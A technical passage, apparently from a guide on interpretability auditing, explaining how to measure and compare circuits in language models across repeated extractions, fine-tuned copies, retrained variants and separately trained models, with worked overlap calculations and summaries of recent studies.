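*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, gives the most detailed measurements of how much extraction varies. In its copying task, the model reads five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The altered prompt replaces the repeated five with random tokens. The researchers ran the task with tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, from rare to common, and with a mixture of all four. They used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models, three times for each kind of token, with new prompts each time.

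Repeated extractions with tokens from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Overlap between different bands was 0.013 to 0.032 lower, a statistically reliable gap in every model. Circuits for rarer tokens were also larger in all but the smallest model. Someone looking only at the wiring might conclude that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

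To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared for only one kind of token and added them to a core of edges found for all five. They compared the gain in accuracy on that kind of token with the average gain on the other four:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other kinds of token}}{\text{gain on the kind that supplied the edges}}$$

If the edges were specific to their own kind of token, efficiency would be near zero. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own kind and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random edges added about one point. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. The supposedly specialised edges were also unstable, since 87–93% of them appeared in only one of the three extractions.

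The remaining advantage on an edge's own kind of token was 1.6 to 2.9 points. It nearly disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros, but this is weak evidence because doing so left the larger models close to chance. Other tests support their conclusion more directly. A circuit from one set of prompts worked about as well on another set from the same band, with an accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02. In the four larger models, the researchers also replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. The output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

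The study also shows that a loose test of faithfulness can make a circuit with important edges missing appear nearly complete. Many circuit studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that supplies at least one edge to the circuit, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. For the core of edges common to all five kinds of token, source-level evaluation inflated accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. These figures apply to the incomplete core, not to the full circuits.

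To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task where a cue at the start of the prompt selects one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and using a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not table lookup, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. The circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Repeated extractions for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, while circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with a transfer efficiency of about −6%.

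This control used tiny networks deliberately built to separate two mechanisms cleanly, so the tests might still miss a subtler difference in a full-sized language model. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement found transfer efficiencies of 94–99%, which suggests that the main result is not specific to copying. But both tasks used Pythia models. ACDC also kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so two circuits that use the same edge at different positions could look identical.

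### A floor and a ceiling for overlap

An overlap score means little until the auditor knows what chance would produce and how well repeated extractions agree. Chance gives a floor. If two circuits each contain a fraction $p$ of the edges, chosen at random, they share a fraction $p^2$ of all edges, and their union covers $2p - p^2$. The expected overlap is approximately

$$J_{\text{floor}} = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

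Circuits in Pythia-1.4b contain about 2.8% of the model's 80,581 edges, or 2,256. Two random sets of this size would share about 63 edges and contain 4,449 distinct edges between them, so the chance floor for intersection over union is 63/4,449, or 0.014. If the circuits contain different fractions $p$ and $q$ of the model's edges, the floor is $pq/(p+q-pq)$.

Repeated extractions from one model give the ceiling for overlap. The table shows the calculated floor for each Pythia model next to the overlaps that Bayat Makou and colleagues measured.

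| Model | Share of edges in circuit | Floor from chance | Overlap, same kind of token | Overlap, different frequency bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.183 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.066 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.022 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.048 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.014 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Suppose an auditor fine-tunes Pythia-1.4b, extracts a circuit of the same size from the result, and finds an overlap of 0.37 with the original's circuit. Out of context, that looks like a substantial change. But the ceiling is 0.385, and the score lies 96% of the way up from the floor:

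$$\frac{0.37 - 0.014}{0.385 - 0.014} = 0.96$$

The two models' circuits agree almost as well as two circuits extracted from one model, so their wiring gives little reason to think that fine-tuning changed anything. If the overlap were 0.10 instead, it would be only 23% of the way from chance to the overlap between repeated extractions. The circuits would share about 410 edges, compared with 63 by chance and about 1,250 between repeated extractions. Ordinary variation in extraction could not plausibly explain a gap that large, provided the repeated extractions agreed closely with one another.

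The same score can mean something different in another model. In Pythia-70m, 0.37 would be only 31% of the way from floor to ceiling and would count as a large difference.

The fine-tuned model needs its own repeated extractions too, because it may be more or less stable than its parent. Suppose an extraction includes edge $e$ with probability $p_e$ in one model and $q_e$ in the other. Two independent extractions share $\sum p_e^2$ edges on average in the first model and $\sum q_e^2$ in the second. An extraction from each shares $\sum p_e q_e$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

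$$\sum_e p_e q_e \le \sqrt{\sum_e p_e^2 \, \sum_e q_e^2}$$

If repeated extractions share 1,200 edges in one model and 800 in the other, circuits from different models should share at most about 980 on average. For a fair comparison, the auditor should compare circuits extracted from different sets of prompts, both within and between models. Using identical prompts only between models could inflate that overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions for models with a billion parameters or more. They also suggest keeping the edges that appear in most extractions, which gives a more stable circuit than any single run.

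### An unrelated task as a control

Random edges are too low a baseline for judging how much two circuits overlap, because some parts of a model contribute to almost everything it does. Two circuits can share those parts without sharing anything specific to the behaviour under audit.

In Li and Subramani's study, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, which shows how large this effect can be. Random sets containing a tenth of a model's components would overlap by about 0.05. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which suggests a general role.

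Even the components that one task's circuit has and another's lacks are usually not specific to that task. When Li and Subramani ablated only these components, they usually damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Edge overlap distinguishes tasks better than node overlap does, but it still needs a control. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for most pairs of different tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25 and an edge overlap of about 0.05 to 0.15. An edge overlap of 0.10 between two models could therefore be seven times the level expected by chance and still be no higher than the overlap between circuits for different tasks.

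An auditor can measure this by choosing a control task that both models perform and that has no evident connection to the behaviour. The auditor extracts the control task's circuit from each model with the same settings, then compares the behaviour's circuit in one model with the control task's circuit in the other, and repeats the comparison with the models swapped. The overlap between the two behaviour circuits is evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that it exceeds these cross-task scores. Interventions need the same control, so ablating the matched parts should damage the behaviour more than the control task.

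Even a score well above this level doesn't establish that two circuits share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58 between a circuit for naming a capital's country and one for naming a word's category. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for number comparisons had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. When overlap is moderate, the auditor has to run each circuit on the other's task to find out whether it works there.

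### When one task hides several mechanisms

All these measurements assume that a model handles every prompt in the set in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that when it does not, a circuit can combine two mechanisms and still have high faithfulness. They combined addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit extracted from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both.

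The same thing can happen within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the kind of words, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. A one-way failure may mean that one circuit is a larger version of the other, so the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

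Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median Jaccard score was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one direction, and 0.54 for those that worked in both.

Averaging attribution scores over the whole set of prompts could hide differences that matter to an audit. A teacher might use two mechanisms where its student has learned only one, or fine-tuning might remove a mechanism that handles a small share of the prompts. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before extraction. Their implementation scores every edge separately for each prompt, clusters the prompts with similar scores, and extracts one circuit per cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this method mostly placed the two variants in different clusters. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from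 a random split.

Clustering is therefore better for suggesting divisions than for confirming them. An auditor can also write variants deliberately and check, within each model, whether a circuit extracted on one variant works on the others. If it doesn't, the auditor needs to compare the two models separately on each variant, repeating the extractions for each one.

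## Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy or an earlier checkpoint

Before comparing two circuits, an auditor has to decide which parts of the two models correspond. This is easiest when one model descends from the other, because same-numbered parts began as exact copies and the residual stream they read from and write to began with the same directions. Auditors therefore pair parts by number by default, and do the same for two checkpoints from one training run.

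### When same-numbered parts stop matching

Long periods of further training can break this pairing. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) extracted circuits for four tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, a type that predicts the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function late in training, just as head 11.0 took over. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

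To test whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model performs the IOI task. They then looked for the same steps at earlier checkpoints, and in larger models. At each checkpoint they identified the relevant heads by what those heads did, not by their numbers. For each step they calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could feed into that point}}$$

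The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. None changed dramatically when individual heads swapped roles. The algorithm stayed the same even as different heads carried it out. But this test covered only IOI, and Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) saw similar handovers in subject–verb agreement, where a model must continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Pythia-1b was 99.0% accurate by step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Early on, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, about 34 billion tokens after step 2,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. None of the 11 models they studied had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end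 of training.

The neurons that process the subject were more stable. Of the 21 that mattered most in Pythia-1b at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set, although most of the circuit's neurons had switched from working with head 15.7 to working with head 13.7. In this case, pairing components by number works for the neurons but not for the heads.

Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than this, but a new training objective can also reorganise a model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that only 40–50% of the most important heads on two tasks were the same before and after researchers retrained GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens. The strongest attention links between tokens overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

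An auditor can check the default pairing by scoring every head in both models on its attention pattern and on the effect of ablating it. If another head in the fine-tuned model fits the parent head's role better than its default match does, the pairing is doubtful. The auditor can also replace the parent head's output with that of its default match, then with those of other fine-tuned heads in the same layer. If the pairing is right, the default match should disturb the parent least. If the developer saved intermediate checkpoints, the auditor can also look for when one head took over another's role.

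### Node overlap

The simplest way to compare the two models' circuits is to count the parts they share. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it on entity tracking, a task in which the model had to name the contents of one of seven boxes described in the prompt. None of the fine-tuning targeted this task, but the two models trained on arithmetic became much better at it.

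Prakash and colleagues traced Llama's performance to 72 attention heads in four groups. "Structure readers" attend to tokens within their own part of the prompt. "Position detectors" find where the box being asked about appeared in the list, and "position transmitters" carry that position to the end of the prompt. "Value fetchers" use this position to attend to the right object and copy its name. The researchers then kept the 72 heads with the same numbers in each fine-tuned model and ablated all the others.

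| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices only | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of about zero. In the arithmetic models, the 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama model.

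When the researchers searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that approximately contained Llama's 72. If the containment were exact, the Jaccard overlap would be 72/175, or 0.41, which looks like a major change even though all of Llama's heads remain. An auditor comparing a model with its parent should therefore also report the share of the parent's circuit that appears in the new one, which here would be close to 1.

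The heads also kept their roles. To test whether heads encode position, Prakash and colleagues took activations from a prompt with a question about the third box and patched them into a prompt with different boxes and objects. If the patched heads encode position, the model should name the third object in the second prompt, whichever box the question there is about. The position detectors and transmitters passed this test in all four models.

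Node overlap can be misleading when many parts have the same importance score. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), the overlap between two models' top heads fell from 0.666 to 0.028 when the researchers broke ties at random.

### Edge overlap

Two circuits can contain the same parts but connect them differently. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on tasks that models initially did badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They mainly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With one LoRA setting, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 92.7% on sequences and from 18.8% to 92.8% on least common multiples.

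At successive checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges and counted how many nodes and edges had entered or left the circuit. If $\Delta s_t$ is the number of changes after checkpoint $t$, $S_0$ is the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit, and $n$ is the number of intervals, the change rate is

$$\Delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\Delta s_t}{S_0}$$

On three tasks the researchers examined closely, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in the other models and when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights.

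Part of this gap comes from the measure. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a circuit can lose many edges before it loses a node. An edge that leaves and later returns counts as two changes, even though it is in both the first and last circuits. The rate also includes ordinary variation between extractions, which can be large.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the edge changes matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues found the five layers whose edges had changed most, then fine-tuned the original model again with larger LoRA matrices in those layers. On sequences, this gave 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random. The advantage was much smaller on some other tasks, such as multiplication and division (96.0% against 95.5%).

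Wang, Hu and colleagues contrast their results with those of Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning kept the original circuit and added to it. The starting points may explain the difference. Llama-7B could already track entities two times out of three, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to build on. In the arithmetic study, the initial circuits reproduced the behavior of models that mostly gave wrong answers, so the study compared circuits behind failed arithmetic with circuits behind successful arithmetic.

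Edge overlap also doesn't show whether one model's circuit would work in the other. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. The top 5% of edges in each base model and its tuned version had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 to 0.49. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of $J$ means that each shares a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of its edges with the other, which is about 65% here.

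Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors overlapped only slightly more, at 0.49 to 0.55, and each worked well in place of the other. Transfer between base and tuned models was less reliable. For low anchors, the base Qwen model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.917, but this fell to 0.291 when Owusu and colleagues ran the base model with the edges that ranked highest in the tuned version. Transfer was often much better for high anchors.

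### Changes in edge weight

An edge can belong to both circuits but matter much more in one of them. To detect this, an auditor can compare the edges' attribution scores, after scaling each model's absolute scores to add up to 1. The scaling matters because raw scores tend to be larger in a model with larger logit differences. If $a_e$ and $b_e$ are an edge's scaled scores in the two models, a weighted version of Jaccard overlap is

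$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(a_e, b_e)}{\sum_e \max(a_e, b_e)}$$

Suppose two circuits have the same four edges, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the parent and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the fine-tuned model. Their ordinary overlap is 1, but their weighted overlap is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. The edge scores can also show which heads gained or lost importance. For example, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) adds up the absolute scores of the edges leaving each head, before and after training a model to reason.

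Fine-tuning changes the weights inside a model's components, so even identical edges with identical scores could carry different information. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes retraining a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Most of the remaining edges had already ranked highly in the original model, but the researchers did not treat this as proof that the computation was unchanged. They also compared answers, and the condensed circuit agreed with the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples.

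### Patching activations from one model into the other

Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, uses two models and one prompt, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. The analyst runs the fine-tuned model and saves the outputs of some heads, then runs the parent model on the same prompt and overwrites the outputs of the same-numbered heads with the saved ones. The result shows how much of the difference between the models passes through those heads. The recovery score works as in ordinary patching, with the parent in place of the altered run and the fine-tuned model in place of the clean run.

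In the entity-tracking experiment, patching only the value fetchers' activations from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, a recovery of about 1. Patching the position transmitters also raised accuracy substantially. Llama could evidently use the fine-tuned models' activations, which it might not have been able to do if fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information.

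This does not show that the value fetchers themselves improved, because they act near the end of the circuit and their outputs in Goat also reflect whatever Goat's earlier layers did better. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes patching activations, which reveals where information takes effect, from patching a component's weights, which can help locate the source of a change. If an auditor copied only the value fetchers' weights into Llama and accuracy still rose to 0.82, that would be evidence that fine-tuning had improved those heads directly.

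A related question is whether a change in the late layers works only together with changes in the early ones. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) addresses it by comparing the effect of the fine-tuned late layers after each model's early layers. Let $y(E, L)$ be the result with early layers $E$ and late layers $L$, each taken from the parent ($P$) or the fine-tuned model ($F$). The comparison is then

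$$\big[y(F,F) - y(F,P)\big] - \big[y(P,F) - y(P,P)\big]$$

A value near zero means the new late layers have the same effect with either model's early layers. If they raise accuracy by 20 points after the fine-tuned early layers but only 5 points after the parent's, the value is 15, and most of the gain depends on changes in both halves.

Patching can also rule out an explanation of what fine-tuning changed. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), fine-tuning substantially improved a model that began at 36.3% accuracy. Transferring the fine-tuned model's activations along a set of Fourier directions, which represent values as points on circles, raised the base model's accuracy only to 37.3%. Transferring them along a few directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions were enough to reach 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

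Patching in both directions is worthwhile because a mixture of two models can behave like neither. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their supervised fine-tuned versions as they process textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, swapping activations at the text's positions did not transfer the difference between the models, but swapping them at later positions did, from layer 12 onward. In another pair, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04, so the change could not be a simple transfer of the fine-tuned behaviour.

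### Retraining with a different objective

An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can make one by retraining an autoregressive model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies two such cases, Qwen2.5-7B retrained as Dream and LLaMA-2-7B retrained as DiffuLLaMA.

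They used four tasks. In IOI and greater-than (completing a range of years), the earlier text determines what counts as a correct answer. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, so early choices have to fit later ones. Semantic infilling asks for a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. For each task and pair, the researchers chose 500 examples that both models got right and kept each model's top 1,000 edges by EAP-IG score. They also calculated the circuit's average depth, with each layer $l$ weighted by its total attribution $A_l$:

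$$\text{average depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen/Dream | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Edge overlap, LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

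Of the four tasks, IOI had the smallest change in average depth in both pairs. In the Qwen pair, its overlap of 0.193 means about 324 of the 1,000 edges were shared. Ablating these edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of random unshared edges left it at 92.4%. Greater-than kept part of its circuit, with a moderate shift towards earlier layers. Countdown kept almost none of its circuit, with only about 16 shared edges in the Qwen pair. It depended on its new early-layer structure, since ablating selected parts of layers 2 to 8 reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for control ablations.

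Semantic infilling is harder to classify because, in the Qwen pair, its edge overlap was higher than IOI's but its average depth moved by about ten layers. The depth results are more reliable than the overlaps. Their direction stayed the same when the researchers resampled prompts or kept fewer edges, whereas a different way of altering the IOI prompts gave an edge overlap of 0.390.

Kong and colleagues suggest that retraining preserves a mechanism where it still suits the new way of generating text. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the new training data. It also covers only successes, and both models solved only about a fifth of the Countdown examples. Even so, an auditor who had checked only IOI would have badly underestimated how much these models changed, so a result for one behaviour should not be assumed to hold for the others.

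### Learning the difference directly

The methods described so far extract a circuit from each model and compare them. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead learned a set of features for the difference between the models. They studied two base models and the reasoning models trained from them, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They mostly analyzed Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model trained from it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

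They replace each MLP block in the reasoning model with the base model's block plus a small auxiliary network, the adapter. For an input $x$,

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature of the input, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what that feature adds to the output. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature adds nothing unless its value before the ReLU is positive. Training adjusts only the adapters. They learn to reproduce the reasoning model's outputs and internal activations, with a penalty for using many features at once.

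The combined model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2–13.6% of tokens, depending on how many features the adapters used. With the base MLP blocks and no adapters, the figure was 28.5%. The adapters needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for networks that reproduce a whole MLP block. An automated classifier labelled only about 9% of the features as related to reasoning behaviour. Most of the others responded to ordinary language or to technical content.

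To see how features work together, the researchers draw an attribution graph for one prediction on one prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the predicted token, and each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another through the base model's weights. In one example, the model had reached the correct answer to a maths problem, 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

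The largest contributions to "Wait" came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These depended on "template" features, which respond to formatting tokens in the prompt, and on token input that passed only through the base model. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the token "70" and no adapter features that checked the answer. The learned changes therefore seem to trigger hesitation from information the base model already represented. Hu and colleagues note that the base model's MLP blocks might still do some checking.

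They tested this account on 5,623 hesitation and template features, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them reduced the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Adding both groups to the model without adapters restored the rate to 5.5. Template features alone gave 0.2 and hesitation features alone gave 1.5, so restoring the rate required both groups. Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

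These graphs describe what changed in more detail than a list of edges does, but they cover only the MLP blocks. The combined model takes its attention heads from the reasoning model, so changes in attention remain unexplained. The method also cannot always distinguish whether fine-tuning removed part of an MLP block or suppressed it. The combined model still contains the whole base block, so if fine-tuning had removed the part, the adapter would have to cancel its output. The adapter would learn the same cancelling features if the part were intact and other neurons in the block counteracted it.

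## Pairing components of separately trained models

Pairing by number works for a fine-tuned model because its parts began as copies of the parent's. The parts of two models trained from different random seeds have no shared origin, and the models may not even have the same number of layers. To compare their circuits, an auditor has to match parts by what they do.

### Why the numbering carries no information

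An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads. If $x$ holds the token vectors, one per row, and $P_i$ is the attention pattern of head $i$, the layer's output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} P_i\, x\, W_i^V (W_i^O)^\top, \qquad P_i = \text{softmax}\big(x\, W_i^Q (W_i^K)^\top x^\top\big)$$

The four $W$ matrices are the head's query, key, value and output weights. Swapping two heads and their weights only changes the order of the terms, so the layer computes the same function. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, which gives about $10^{104}$ ways to number its heads without affecting its behaviour. MLP neurons have the same symmetry, provided each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Nothing makes training from a different seed arrive at the same order.

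The weights inside a head are arbitrary too, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix $U$ and the other by its inverse has no effect:

$$(W^Q U^\top)(W^K U^{-1})^\top = W^Q (W^K)^\top$$

The value and output matrices have the same freedom. Apart from degenerate cases, these transformations and the reordering of heads are the only changes to the weights that preserve the layer's function. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which puts a rotation between the query and key matrices. Tran and colleagues prove that $U$ can then only rotate and rescale certain pairs of dimensions, while the value and output matrices remain unrestricted. Two heads that do the same thing can therefore have very different weights, and comparing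 the matrices entry by entry would miss the match.

This result applies to layers that compute exactly the same function. Layers in separately trained models don't, so a head in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

Pairing is also harder when models have different numbers of layers. Layer 8 of a 16-layer model is at the same relative depth as layer 14 of a 28-layer model, but relative depth is only a rough guide to which layers correspond. Trott found that even in models of the same size, the layer where previous-token heads formed could depend on the seed.

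### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The most direct way to match components across two models is to run both models on the same inputs and measure how similarly each pair of components behaves. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this for image-recognition networks in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of one network from different random starting points, and all four reached 58.7–58.8% accuracy. They then took each unit in one network and calculated how strongly its activations correlated with those of every unit in the same layer of another network, over a large set of images.

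They then paired the units in two ways. Nearest-neighbour pairing, which they call semi-matching, gives each unit in the first network its most similar unit in the second, even if another unit already has that partner. One-to-one pairing uses each unit once and maximises the total similarity. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with three heads from each of two models:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
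|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Nearest-neighbour pairing matches both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, 2.35, matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. Taking the highest score first would pair A1 with B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.90.

With three heads, an analyst can check all six possible pairings. With 12 there are 479 million, so analysts use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best total without trying them all. It starts by subtracting each score from the highest in its row, which gives the cost of denying that head its best match:

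| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| A3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |

Some head must be paired with B2, and the smallest entry in the B2 column is 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from the whole column turns the entry for A1 and B2 into a zero. The table now has a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column (A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3), and that set is the best pairing. If no such set existed, the algorithm would keep adjusting the rows and columns until one appeared.

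One-to-one pairing works badly when the models divide a job differently. Suppose the similarity between A1 and B2 were 0.25 instead of 0.80. The best one-to-one pairing would then match A2 with B2, despite a similarity of only 0.30, even though A2 behaves much like B1. If A1 and A2 share a job that B1 does alone, the right correspondence is many-to-one, and B2 has no partner. Li and colleagues describe the same situation, in which one network uses six filters to represent faces and another uses five. A one-to-one pairing would match the sixth filter with something almost unrelated.

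In their networks, one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching agreed for most units, especially those with close matches. Where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. The nearest-neighbour correlations in the first layer ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart. An auditor should therefore set a minimum similarity and leave components below it unpaired.

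Nearest-neighbour pairing also depends on which model the analyst starts from. In the original table, starting from model B pairs both B1 and B2 with A1 and leaves A2 unpaired. Keeping only the pairs found in both directions gives a shorter but safer list, here A1–B1 and A3–B3.

When two models differ in size, nearest-neighbour pairing allows parts of the larger one to remain unmatched. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses it for this reason, choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring their similarity on another. Using separate inputs matters because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate the true similarity. With 700 candidates, some part will probably look similar to the target by luck.

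For two models with the same architecture, blending their weights offers a further check on a one-to-one pairing. The analyst reorders the second model's parts to match the first's, then tests models partway between the two. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights and $L$ is the loss, the barrier between them is

$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1}\big[L(t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B) - tL(\theta_A) - (1-t)L(\theta_B)\big]$$

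A barrier near zero means the blended models work about as well as the originals, which would be surprising if the pairing were wrong. Tran and colleagues matched heads with the Hungarian algorithm before running this test and found that the result depends heavily on the type of position encoding. A high barrier therefore doesn't prove that the pairing is wrong.

### How well attention heads match across training runs

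In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attention head has a counterpart after retraining. They tested 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. They trained each configuration from 50 different seeds, except the 12-layer models, which they trained from five.

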